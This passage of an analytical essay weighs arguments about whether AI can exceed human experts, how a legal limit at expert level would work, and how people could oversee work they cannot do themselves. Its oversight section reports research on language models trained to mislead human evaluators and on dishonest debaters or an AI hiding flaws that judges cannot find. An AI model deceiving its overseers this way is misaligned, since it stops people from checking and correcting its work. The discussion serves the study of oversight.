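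The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects further objections. Paul Benacerraf argued that if the mind is a formal system, it may be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

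The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and by assumption I can't do anything that F′ can't. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

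The weak point is again the claim that one can know one's own reasoning is sound. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and that only "unassailable" truths count, but he didn't make clear how to identify those truths. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

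Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would have little bearing on whether machine ability stops at the human level, because he claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine could fail to recognize its own Gödel sentence and still be better than every mathematician at everything mathematicians are paid to do. AI's recent success with open problems in mathematics undermines the broader hope that research mathematics would need a kind of insight that no computer has. It doesn't refute Lucas, though, because a proof that a computer can check is a theorem of some formal system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that such theorems, as a class, are beyond machines.

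Lucas's argument also applies only to machines that work like formal systems, and David Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that engineers could build other kinds. Penrose thought the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, but if brains can use those processes, artificial devices might too.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The failure of these arguments does not show that machines will keep improving. The best-known positive argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose key sentences from 1965 appear in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*:

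1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, but Gizmodo includes it. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but his argument doesn't include any dates.

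A more serious problem is that Good's definition already puts his first machine far above people, so the argument can't show that machines will pass the human level. Good (1962) addressed this in an earlier version. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. If a future genius would cost only slightly more to build than an ordinary baby, it would be a strange coincidence for progress to stop at the human level. This assumes that intelligence keeps growing with the size and cost of the machine, which Good had no way to test.

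### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's argument includes the step that Good's 1965 version left out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. Unless defeaters intervene, people will create AI before long.
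2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will eventually exist.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so Searle's doubts about whether machines understand do not affect the argument.

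Chalmers gives two arguments for premise (1). First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. General models that prepare tax returns and help solve open problems in mathematics are now more direct evidence for premise (1) than either argument, though their abilities are still uneven.

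Premise (2) matters most for a limit, because it takes machines past the human level. Chalmers argues for it as follows:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.

Not every method is extendible. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers notes that getting better at conceiving them would not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But he thinks that ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, and that a simulated brain would help researchers find an extendible method.

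The argument depends heavily on the method being "extendible", meaning that it can keep improving past the human level. A method might instead improve steadily up to that level and then stop, and past progress can't rule this out for a task on which machines are still below experts. But developers built today's general models by machine learning, one of the methods that Chalmers expected to be extendible, and the same family of methods has already produced systems far better than people at chess and at predicting protein shapes. Anyone who expects machine learning to stop at the human level on other tasks has to explain how those tasks are different.

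Premise (3) repeats Good's argument. It depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

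That difference is enormous for anyone worried about superintelligence, but a limit at the human level would apply either way. If the first machine past the human level were 10 percent better than the best human and its successors were never more than 21 percent better, the limit would still forbid all of them. Showing that the limit would forbid something therefore requires only premises (1) and (2). For a single task, it requires neither, because one narrow superhuman system is enough.

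The condition about defeaters also allows for a limit. Chalmers divides defeaters into unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and failures of motivation, such as people choosing not to build the machines or preventing others from doing so. A law that kept AI at expert level would be a motivational defeater. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely reason that the explosion might not happen, so people who cite his argument to show that superintelligence is inevitable have misread it. But he doubts that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed the idea at the US Military Academy at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such machines, for fear that a foreign power would build them first.

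### Speed, memory and copies

Physical comparisons between brains and computers give a separate reason to doubt that human ability is near the maximum. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) lists several. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres per second, and optical signals travel about a million times faster. A skull has to fit through the birth canal and a brain has to run on energy from food, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse and have as much memory as its owner will pay for. People can also copy and edit a program much more easily than a brain.

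The speed figures are easy to overrate, because a processor does very little in one cycle, while billions of neurons work at the same time. In 1965, Good expected computers to have a millionfold advantage in pulse speed, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a vast number of things in parallel. The figures show that the brain's materials and size are not the best possible, but not that a machine with faster parts will think better.

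Engineers also can't make everything that physics allows. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, which was obviously possible but which nobody could ever recreate. The group answers that a superhuman machine is different because many designs would work, and nobody has to match one of them molecule by molecule.

The argument from copying is stronger than the argument from speed because it works even if no single system ever surpasses an expert. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an expert-level program, each five times as fast as a person. In a year they do 5,000 years of expert work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that automating what people can do now, at much larger scale and speed, could lead to results beyond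 anything people accomplish. A limit only on the quality of each answer would allow this.

Shah and colleagues also make the general claim. They "do not see any fundamental blockers" that would hold AI systems to the human level under the current way of building them. They list this among their background assumptions, under the heading "No human ceiling", and conclude that developers should prepare for more powerful systems. This is a judgment by people who know the technology well, not a proof, and failing to find an obstacle is weaker evidence than finding a reason why there can't be one. Their cautious conclusion still seems right, since preparing for machines that never arrive would do much less harm than being unprepared for ones that do.

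### Stalling at the researchers' own level

Perhaps people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers mentions the possibility and finds it implausible, and the history of chess shows that it isn't true of every skill. None of Deep Blue's programmers could have beaten Kasparov. By late 2023 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Chess ratings predict a player's average score from the gap *d* to a stronger opponent:

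expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With a rating gap of 706 points, Carlsen would score about 1.7 points in a hundred games. This figure is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

The two ratings come from Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, which argues that chess is a misleading example. A chess program can get better just by calculating more, but most important tasks depend on knowledge. A physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks would not gain a superhuman understanding by reading 180 more. The essay therefore predicted that on many tasks AI would start to plateau around the human level once it reached the frontier of human knowledge.

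Machine ability did not stop at the human level in mathematics, where general models have since helped solve problems that had long been open. But mathematicians can extend their knowledge by reasoning alone, which inventors usually can't do. The essay gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good filament for his light bulb. A machine might suggest better candidates, but somebody would still have to make the filaments and see how long they lasted.

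This is a good reason to expect slower progress in fields that depend on experiments. It is not a reason to expect machines to stop at the *human* level, because human researchers have to wait for the same experiments. A machine that chose its experiments a little better than Edison did would already be ahead of him. AlphaFold also shows that a system can go beyond the frontier of human knowledge when it learns from measurements of the world. (Whether a system that learns only from human work can surpass the people who produced it is a separate question.)

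### Limits of prediction

Some things are hard for anyone to predict, however intelligent. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasting. Forecasters never measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors grow over time. Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the initial error then gains only two more days of useful forecast, and gaining ten days would take measurements 32 times as precise. A brilliant forecaster with the same instruments would face the same limit. Sotala thinks similar limits apply to predictions about human societies.

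Sotala points out that the existence of these limits does not mean people are close to them. If people were, superhuman machines would have little to add. How close people are probably differs by profession. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, including weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and others in which they perform badly, including parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. He attributed part of the difference to feedback. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained and can practise the same task repeatedly, while people in many of the jobs with poor performance get much less useful feedback.

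Bad performance could therefore have two causes. If parole officers predict reoffending badly because they rarely find out what happened to the people they assessed, a machine with thousands of complete case histories might do much better. If they do badly because reoffending depends largely on chance events after release, no person or machine will do much better, and a limit on machines would be pointless. A regulator can't tell which is true from the experts' performance alone. AI Impacts gives clearer examples of tasks with little room for improvement. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody can be much better than an ordinary person at writing down a phone number, although a machine can do it faster and more cheaply.

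### One scale or many

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a quantity that can be extended beyond the human range. Aaronson published their exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, in 2022. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about how people differ, but he compares IQ to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how a car works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by raising it. He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but they use different technology for each, and no single "superpower" underlies both.

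Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied that we could recognize a superintelligence. For instance, it might be as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as he was beyond an average person. Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was hard, but people did eventually combine them in one device.

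Evidence since then partly supports both Aaronson and Pinker. A single general model now does both an accountant's routine work and research mathematics, the kind of combination Aaronson had in mind. But its abilities don't all improve together, and models still do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Pinker is right that a high score on one task is not enough to predict the score on another.

Chalmers tried to make his argument work without a single scale. The argument needs an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of it, and other abilities that improve as a result. Pinker could still deny that the other abilities would improve, and Chalmers agrees that this is an open question. He expects the link to be stronger for the ability to do science than for, say, the ability to be happy.

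If Pinker is right, his argument is an objection to forecasts of superintelligence. But performance and breadth limits don't depend on the concept of superintelligence, because neither requires anyone to say how intelligent a machine is overall.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at two important tasks: forecasting political events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in such tasks cannot be eliminated and that trained people are already close to the minimum.

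Nobody can observe that minimum directly. If the best forecasters stop improving, they may have reached it, or they may lack ideas that a machine would have. The claim also fits persuasion less well than forecasting. An election can turn on accidents that no forecaster could know about, but a persuader can ask questions, notice what isn't working and try something else, so failure needn't be due to chance. Experiments can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but until they settle it, regulators shouldn't treat it as a known ceiling.

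Even if machines never become more persuasive than the best humans, they could have far more influence because they can talk to more people. Suppose the best human fraudster can talk one stranger in ten into handing over money. The fraudster might hold 50 conversations a day and find five victims. A program with the same success rate that held a million conversations a day would find 100,000. Limiting how persuasive a machine can be in each conversation would not prevent this, so a government worried about mass manipulation would also have to limit the number of conversations.

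## What counts as a task a human expert can perform

A rule that limits AI to what human experts can do has to specify who the experts are, how many work together, how long they have and what tools they use. These choices can matter more than the form of the limit.

### Which expert

Suppose a program examines 100 retinal photographs that show disease and finds it in 93. On the same photographs, a typical eye specialist finds 85 cases, the best specialist finds 95, and a panel of five specialists with a week to discuss them finds 98. A performance limit set at the typical specialist's level forbids the program, but one set at the level of the best specialist or the panel permits it.

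The task limit permits the program in every case, because specialists already do this kind of work. For other tasks, the answer depends on whether "expert" can mean a team. No individual can design an airliner, but a company of engineers can do it in several years. If a team counts, the task limit allows AI to attempt most of what industry and science already do.

Under the breadth limit, the choice of expert determines how good a system has to be in a field before that field counts toward the limit. Suppose an assistant matches typical professionals in law, medicine and engineering but not the best ones. It breaks the limit if "expert" means a typical professional, but not if it means the best one alive.

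Possible standards vary enormously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, places human-level AI at roughly the ability of the median person. Its standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A system could be far better than any living expert and still not meet the standard for superintelligence.

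*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims of AI outperforming "humans" often depend on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". A company advertising its product has a reason to compare it with weak human performers, but under a performance limit the company would want to compare it with the strongest team it could find.

### A thousand fast copies

If 1,000 copies of an expert-level program each worked 20 times as fast as a person, a human expert could perform any single step of their work, but in a year they would do 20,000 expert-years of it, as much as 500 people do in 40-year careers. That assumes each copy runs only as long as a person works, about 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Copies that ran continuously would do nearly 100,000 expert-years.

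The task limit permits every step. A performance limit permits the whole operation unless speed counts as part of performance, in which case it forbids running even one copy of the program. The breadth limit permits the operation as long as the program works in one field.

How much the copies achieve depends on whether they can divide the work. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, to teams of AI agents. If *F* is the share of a job that can be divided, *N* the number of agents and *E* the efficiency with which they coordinate, then:

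speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *F*) + *F*/(*N* × *E*))

Suppose a research project would take one person 100 years, 95 percent of the work can be divided, and no time is spent on coordination. A thousand human experts would need about 5.1 years, because five years of the work has to happen in sequence. A thousand copies of an AI working at 20 times human speed would need about three months. A million copies would also need about three months, because extra copies don't speed up the part that can't be divided. If one of the five sequential years is spent waiting for an experiment, working faster doesn't shorten that year, and the copies would need about 1.2 years.

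Coordinating several agents can produce worse results than using one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations. One kind of team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Another did 70 percent worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. But they gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. The result is a reason not to divide a fixed budget among many agents, but it is less relevant to a company that can afford to give every copy a full budget.

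So 20,000 expert-years fairly describes the output when the work consists of separate cases, such as tax returns or a search for flaws in thousands of programs. For a single project, it is closer to an upper bound. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) allows for a very large gap between expert-years and actual progress. It imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. That is nominally a million researcher-years every year, but the paper points out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into one year.

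Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions of very fast human-level systems amounted to superintelligence, even if no single system was more capable than a person. To prevent this, a government has to limit the total amount of work the systems do, for example by licensing an operator for a certain number of expert-years of work per year.

### Fifty fields in one system

A single system with expert skill in fifty fields would have a broader range than any human expert. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures machines against a well-educated individual and describes the combined knowledge and skills of all such individuals as a "superhuman aggregate". Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matches experts across a broad set of tasks, without surpassing them in any, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, though weaker than the one they define.

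The breadth limit is meant to forbid a system that matches human experts in fifty fields. A performance limit permits it if the regulator tests one field at a time. Problems that need several fields at once are harder to classify. Fifty fields make 19,600 groups of three, and for most of those groups, probably no one alive is an expert in all three fields. If a medical implant starts to fail, for instance, the manufacturer may need a surgeon, a materials engineer and a product-liability lawyer. The task limit lets AI handle the whole problem only if a team counts as an expert. The system might also do better than the team because it doesn't have to explain the engineering to the lawyer. It would then break a performance limit without being better than any of the three in their own field.

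A developer could try to avoid a breadth limit by building fifty narrow programs that pass work to one another. Genewein and colleagues consider this a plausible route to superintelligence, since a group of specialized agents could solve problems that none of its members could. The law would therefore have to define "one system". In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter argued that no natural line separates one version of a chatbot from the next, or two conversations with the same version. Even if that is right, a regulator could draw a practical line by treating all the programs that one company runs together as a single system.

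### Tools and moving standards

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. If the computer counts as a mathematician's tool, human experts can prove theorems this way. A pocket calculator would then also be allowed under a performance limit, because an accountant with a calculator is as good at arithmetic as the calculator.

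If experts may use any tool, the task limit forbids nothing. A biologist with AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they allow their imaginary teams of experts only the technology of 2010.

Taking away all of the experts' tools also produces a poor comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists diagnosing difficult published cases among the tests on which AI has outperformed doctors, but notes that the doctors worked without search. In practice, doctors look things up, so a performance limit based on this test would hold AI below the standard patients already get from doctors. It would also lower the threshold for the breadth limit, because an assistant would reach "expert level" in medicine sooner if the doctors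 it was compared with had no reference books.

The human standard also changes over time. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals studied how such programs played, and their own play improved. Under a performance limit tied to current professionals, the same program could be illegal one year and legal a few years later. Under the breadth limit, a system could likewise become legal if experts in a few fields improved enough to surpass it. The task limit changes less often, when people learn to do a new kind of task.

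A strict performance limit would slow this process, since people learn less from a machine that is no better than they are. The human standard could also fall. If eye specialists let a program read all the photographs for ten years, they might get worse at reading them, and the program would then have to get worse too. A law can avoid this by fixing the standard at the human level on a particular date, but by 2050 the law might hold machines below the level of an ordinary doctor.

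### The wording of the task

Human experts can predict tomorrow's weather, but they may not be able to predict tomorrow's highest temperature to within one degree, 99 days out of 100. If a regulator can include the required accuracy in the description of a task, a limit on which tasks AI may perform becomes a limit on how well it may perform them.

A task's description can also include a method. Biologists can determine a protein's shape in the laboratory, so AlphaFold passes the task limit if the task is "find the shape of a protein", but fails if it is "predict the shape from the sequence alone". If the task is "prove a theorem", which human experts can do, an AI could work on any open problem in mathematics. The task limit depends more on wording than the other two do, and a company's lawyers would look for the broadest description that a court might accept.

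A limit on performance depends on which measure is used. A forecasting program might have a lower average error than human forecasters but miss more of the rare, dangerous storms. A limit on breadth depends on how one divides up the fields, since medicine could count as one field or dozens. Regulators would have to settle both questions before testing a system, because anyone who knows the results can choose the wording that gives the verdict they want.

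### Why AI abilities are uneven

These problems would be smaller if AI had the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a person, just at a higher or lower overall level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it almost certainly won't. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and even within one field it can combine great insight with mistakes that few people would make.

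They attribute this to the different origins of the two kinds of intelligence. Human abilities come from evolution and life in a body, so people find it easy to pick up a cup and hard to multiply large numbers. AI systems have a different architecture, learn from different material and are built for goals their makers chose. Even when they reach the same results as people, they often use different methods, so they fail in different cases.

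Researchers can, for example, make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another by altering a picture in ways that no person notices. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to patterns people can't see, which help them with ordinary pictures and mislead them with altered ones. Critics took the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody considers proof that humans lack intelligence.

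*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the unevenness of language models to particular missing abilities, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. Developers may well add some of these abilities, but that wouldn't necessarily make the models more even, because they can also improve in the areas where they already lead.

Most jobs need many abilities, so a system at expert level on a whole job is usually superhuman at parts of it. A litigator has to search documents, remember case law, write briefs and judge what will persuade a particular jury. A machine can't do the job until its weakest ability is good enough, and by then its other abilities are probably well past the human level. If a job needs ten skills and a machine reaches expert level in one more each year, it will have had nine years to improve further at the first skill by the time it reaches expert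 level in the last.

In other jobs, a machine can reach expert level because a superhuman strength makes up for a weakness, as Deep Blue's search made up for its lack of a master's intuition. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues expect that the first general system to match the median person on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many.

This is a serious problem for a performance limit. If the limit applies to each part of a job, it forbids nearly every machine that could do the whole job as well as an expert, unless the developer deliberately weakens the machine. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, similarly says that chatbots' best skills would have to be "dumbed down" to match a normal human's. If the limit applies only to the whole job, it permits the litigation program with its superhuman document search, and a customer can buy the program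 and use only the search.

The task limit is hard to apply to any part of a job that no person could do, such as comparing every sentence in a million documents with every other. The breadth limit is unclear about a system that beats most professionals on average in thirty fields but makes an absurd mistake in each of them once a week. Few employers would call that system an expert, though it might worry the people who wanted the limit.

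### Whether human level is the wrong threshold

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject "human-level intelligence" as a standard. They call it shifting, because people stopped regarding chess as a mark of high intelligence once machines mastered it. They also call it vague, because for any formula that combines many abilities into one score, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They consider it arguably unprincipled because it rewards whatever our species happens to be good at. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes human ability as a collection of specialized skills and argues that there is no reason to treat it as the "natural reference point for progress".

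The vagueness objection is strongest against the breadth limit, because someone has to list the fields and decide how many are too many. A limit on a single task doesn't need an overall score, so the objection has little force there.

The objection that human ability is an unprincipled standard is weaker against using it as a limit on AI than against using it as a measure of intelligence. Someone might choose human ability as a limit because people have to check the work, just as builders make doorways to fit human height. Neither choice implies that human ability or human height is the best possible.

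A more practical objection is that some abilities, such as hacking, may be dangerous well before a machine exceeds people at them. For known dangers, a threshold on the dangerous ability is better than a comparison with human experts. The comparison is more useful for dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it is an unreliable warning there too, because a system with strange intelligence can be below human level on most tests and still do surprisingly well on one.

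### What a workable line would specify

Supporters of a limit can reply that law often relies on vague standards. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but leaves the government to define that phrase. In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, the Department for Transport rejected the average driver as a standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The public's responses produced no clear definition of "careful and competent", so the department described behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It said any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and from drivers who are sober and attentive and obey the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority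 uses a more exact standard, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The British standard, however, is a minimum, while a performance limit is a maximum. A manufacturer can deal with uncertainty about a minimum by building a safer car, but a developer unsure of a maximum has to build a worse product. The Department for Transport also decided against a standard above "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined one that officials could measure. Inspectors would need such a measurable standard to enforce a maximum.

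Patent law defines its imaginary expert in more detail. An invention has to be non-obvious to a "skilled person". The European Patent Office (EPO)'s *Guidelines for Examination* give this person average knowledge and ability, the field's normal means for routine work, and what was common knowledge on a particular date. The EPO's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal* adds that the skilled person may be a team. This definition answers most of the questions a task limit would raise, but legislators couldn't simply copy it. As epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* explains, the skilled person is not an innovator, so a task limit based on this person would forbid AI to invent anything that deserved a patent.

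A workable performance limit might read as follows:

- A program may not find diabetic eye disease in more cases than the median of 30 practising specialists, at the same rate of false alarms, on photographs that the regulator keeps secret.
- The specialists work alone, take up to ten minutes per photograph and use the software that was normal in 2026, apart from AI.
- The regulator repeats the test with new specialists every five years.
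- No operator may run more than 40 specialist-years of work in a year.

Researchers already make comparisons almost this exact. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. Experts and models had the same limits on computing and time, and the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach comparable scores.

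Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. If a relative limit allowed machines to be up to twice as efficient as experts, a regulator couldn't tell from this test whether the model had exceeded it. The choice of measure also matters. The best models' efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

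Such tests are also expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn needed three experts per task on average, and a general model can do thousands of tasks. A regulator could afford comparisons of this quality for a short list of tasks, but not for everything the model does.

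## Tasks that experts can check but cannot perform

Testing a program against thirty specialists shows how often it is right, but someone who relies on a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is right. The oversight argument for keeping AI to what experts can do starts from this need:

1. People should use AI only where they can tell good work from bad.
2. People can judge only work that they could do themselves.
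3. So people should use AI only for work that they could do themselves.

The conclusion is the task limit. The argument also supports a performance limit if premise (2) means that nobody can judge work that is better than their own. Premise (2) is much weaker than premise (1), which is a reasonable rule as long as "people" includes experts who act for others. For instance, patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can.

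### Judging and doing

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes, even if they could never have found the factors.

People can also misjudge work that they could do themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from human evaluators, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for short programs. Both are ordinary tasks that people can do if they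 have enough time.

The time needed for checking is a serious constraint when AI does a lot of work. Suppose a thousand fast copies of an AI do 20,000 expert-years of work in a year. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, 2,000 experts would have to check it full time. A task limit permits all this work, even if the operator employs only five people to review it.

Premise (2) is partly true, because judging and doing often depend on the same knowledge. A reader who knows no contract law won't notice that a contract lacks an important clause. Experts can also check work by redoing it and comparing the results, which is slow but needs no special evidence. They can't use that method when a machine does something they can't do, so they need another way to check it.

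### Four classes of task

Whether they have another way depends on the task:

| How people can judge the result | Example | Where the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts could do the task themselves | Preparing a tax return | There may be more returns than experts have time to review |
| Experts can only check the result | Finding a security flaw in a program and demonstrating it | Nobody can demonstrate so easily that no flaws remain |
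| Only outcomes or another machine can settle it | Predicting a protein's shape, or proving a theorem in millions of lines | The outcome may come too late, or people may have set the machine to check the wrong thing |
| Nobody can check it | Advising which of two pension reforms will leave people better off in forty years | Nobody will ever see what the other reform would have done |

Experts can check some work that they can't do themselves, so the oversight argument doesn't apply to every task beyond their abilities. For example, biologists can easily test AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes against measurements. In 2020, the organizers of CASP, a protein-prediction competition, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organizers regarded 90 as roughly comparable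 to laboratory results. Such results don't show that the next prediction is right, but biologists can use them to judge how far to rely on it, and can still measure the protein if a mistake would have serious consequences.

Human experts already do some of the work in the bottom row. Economists advise on pensions, for example, and nobody can reliably tell which of them gave the best advice. Because experts give this advice, the task limit would let AI give it too, even though premise (1) is a warning against exactly this kind of work.

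### Finding, checking and debating

Computer scientists have studied the difference between finding and checking solutions for decades. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A giant sudoku is in NP because checking a completed grid only takes a look at every row, column and box, even though filling it in may take an enormous search. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given position in certain games on large boards. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think each class is larger than the one before.

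In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, used complexity classes to model oversight. They treated the human judge as a computer that can solve only problems in P. If an AI gives the judge an answer with evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP. If two AIs argue for opposite answers and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

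Debate can help experts check work they cannot perform, because the judge never has to follow the whole argument. Suppose an AI reports the total of a million receipts and a second AI says the total is wrong. The first AI has to split its total into two subtotals, one for each half of the receipts. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the second AI chooses that one. The first AI then splits that subtotal in the same way. After 20 rounds they reach a single receipt, because 2^20 is just over a million, and the judge only has to read that receipt.

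Irving and colleagues tried a small version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program that saw only six pixels, recognized 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were random. When two AIs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, it recognized 88.9 percent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues later ran debates about short stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, up from 60 percent without a debate. This is encouraging, but the judges could easily have answered the questions if they had read the stories, so the experiment is weaker evidence about judges who lack the ability to answer the questions themselves.

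The parallel with complexity classes fails in several ways. A computer that checks a sudoku never accepts a wrong solution, whereas Wen's evaluators accepted many wrong answers. Also, a short piece of evidence can show that the answer to an NP question is yes, but there may be none to show that it is no. For example, one working attack proves that a program has a security flaw, but to know that an AI has hidden no flaw in the program, people need evidence that none exists.

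The result about debate also assumes perfect play, which may be beyond any real AI. Without perfect play, a dishonest debater can make a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 percent likely to be right, there is only a 37 percent chance that all of them are. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but almost any step it picks for the judge to examine will turn out to be sound.

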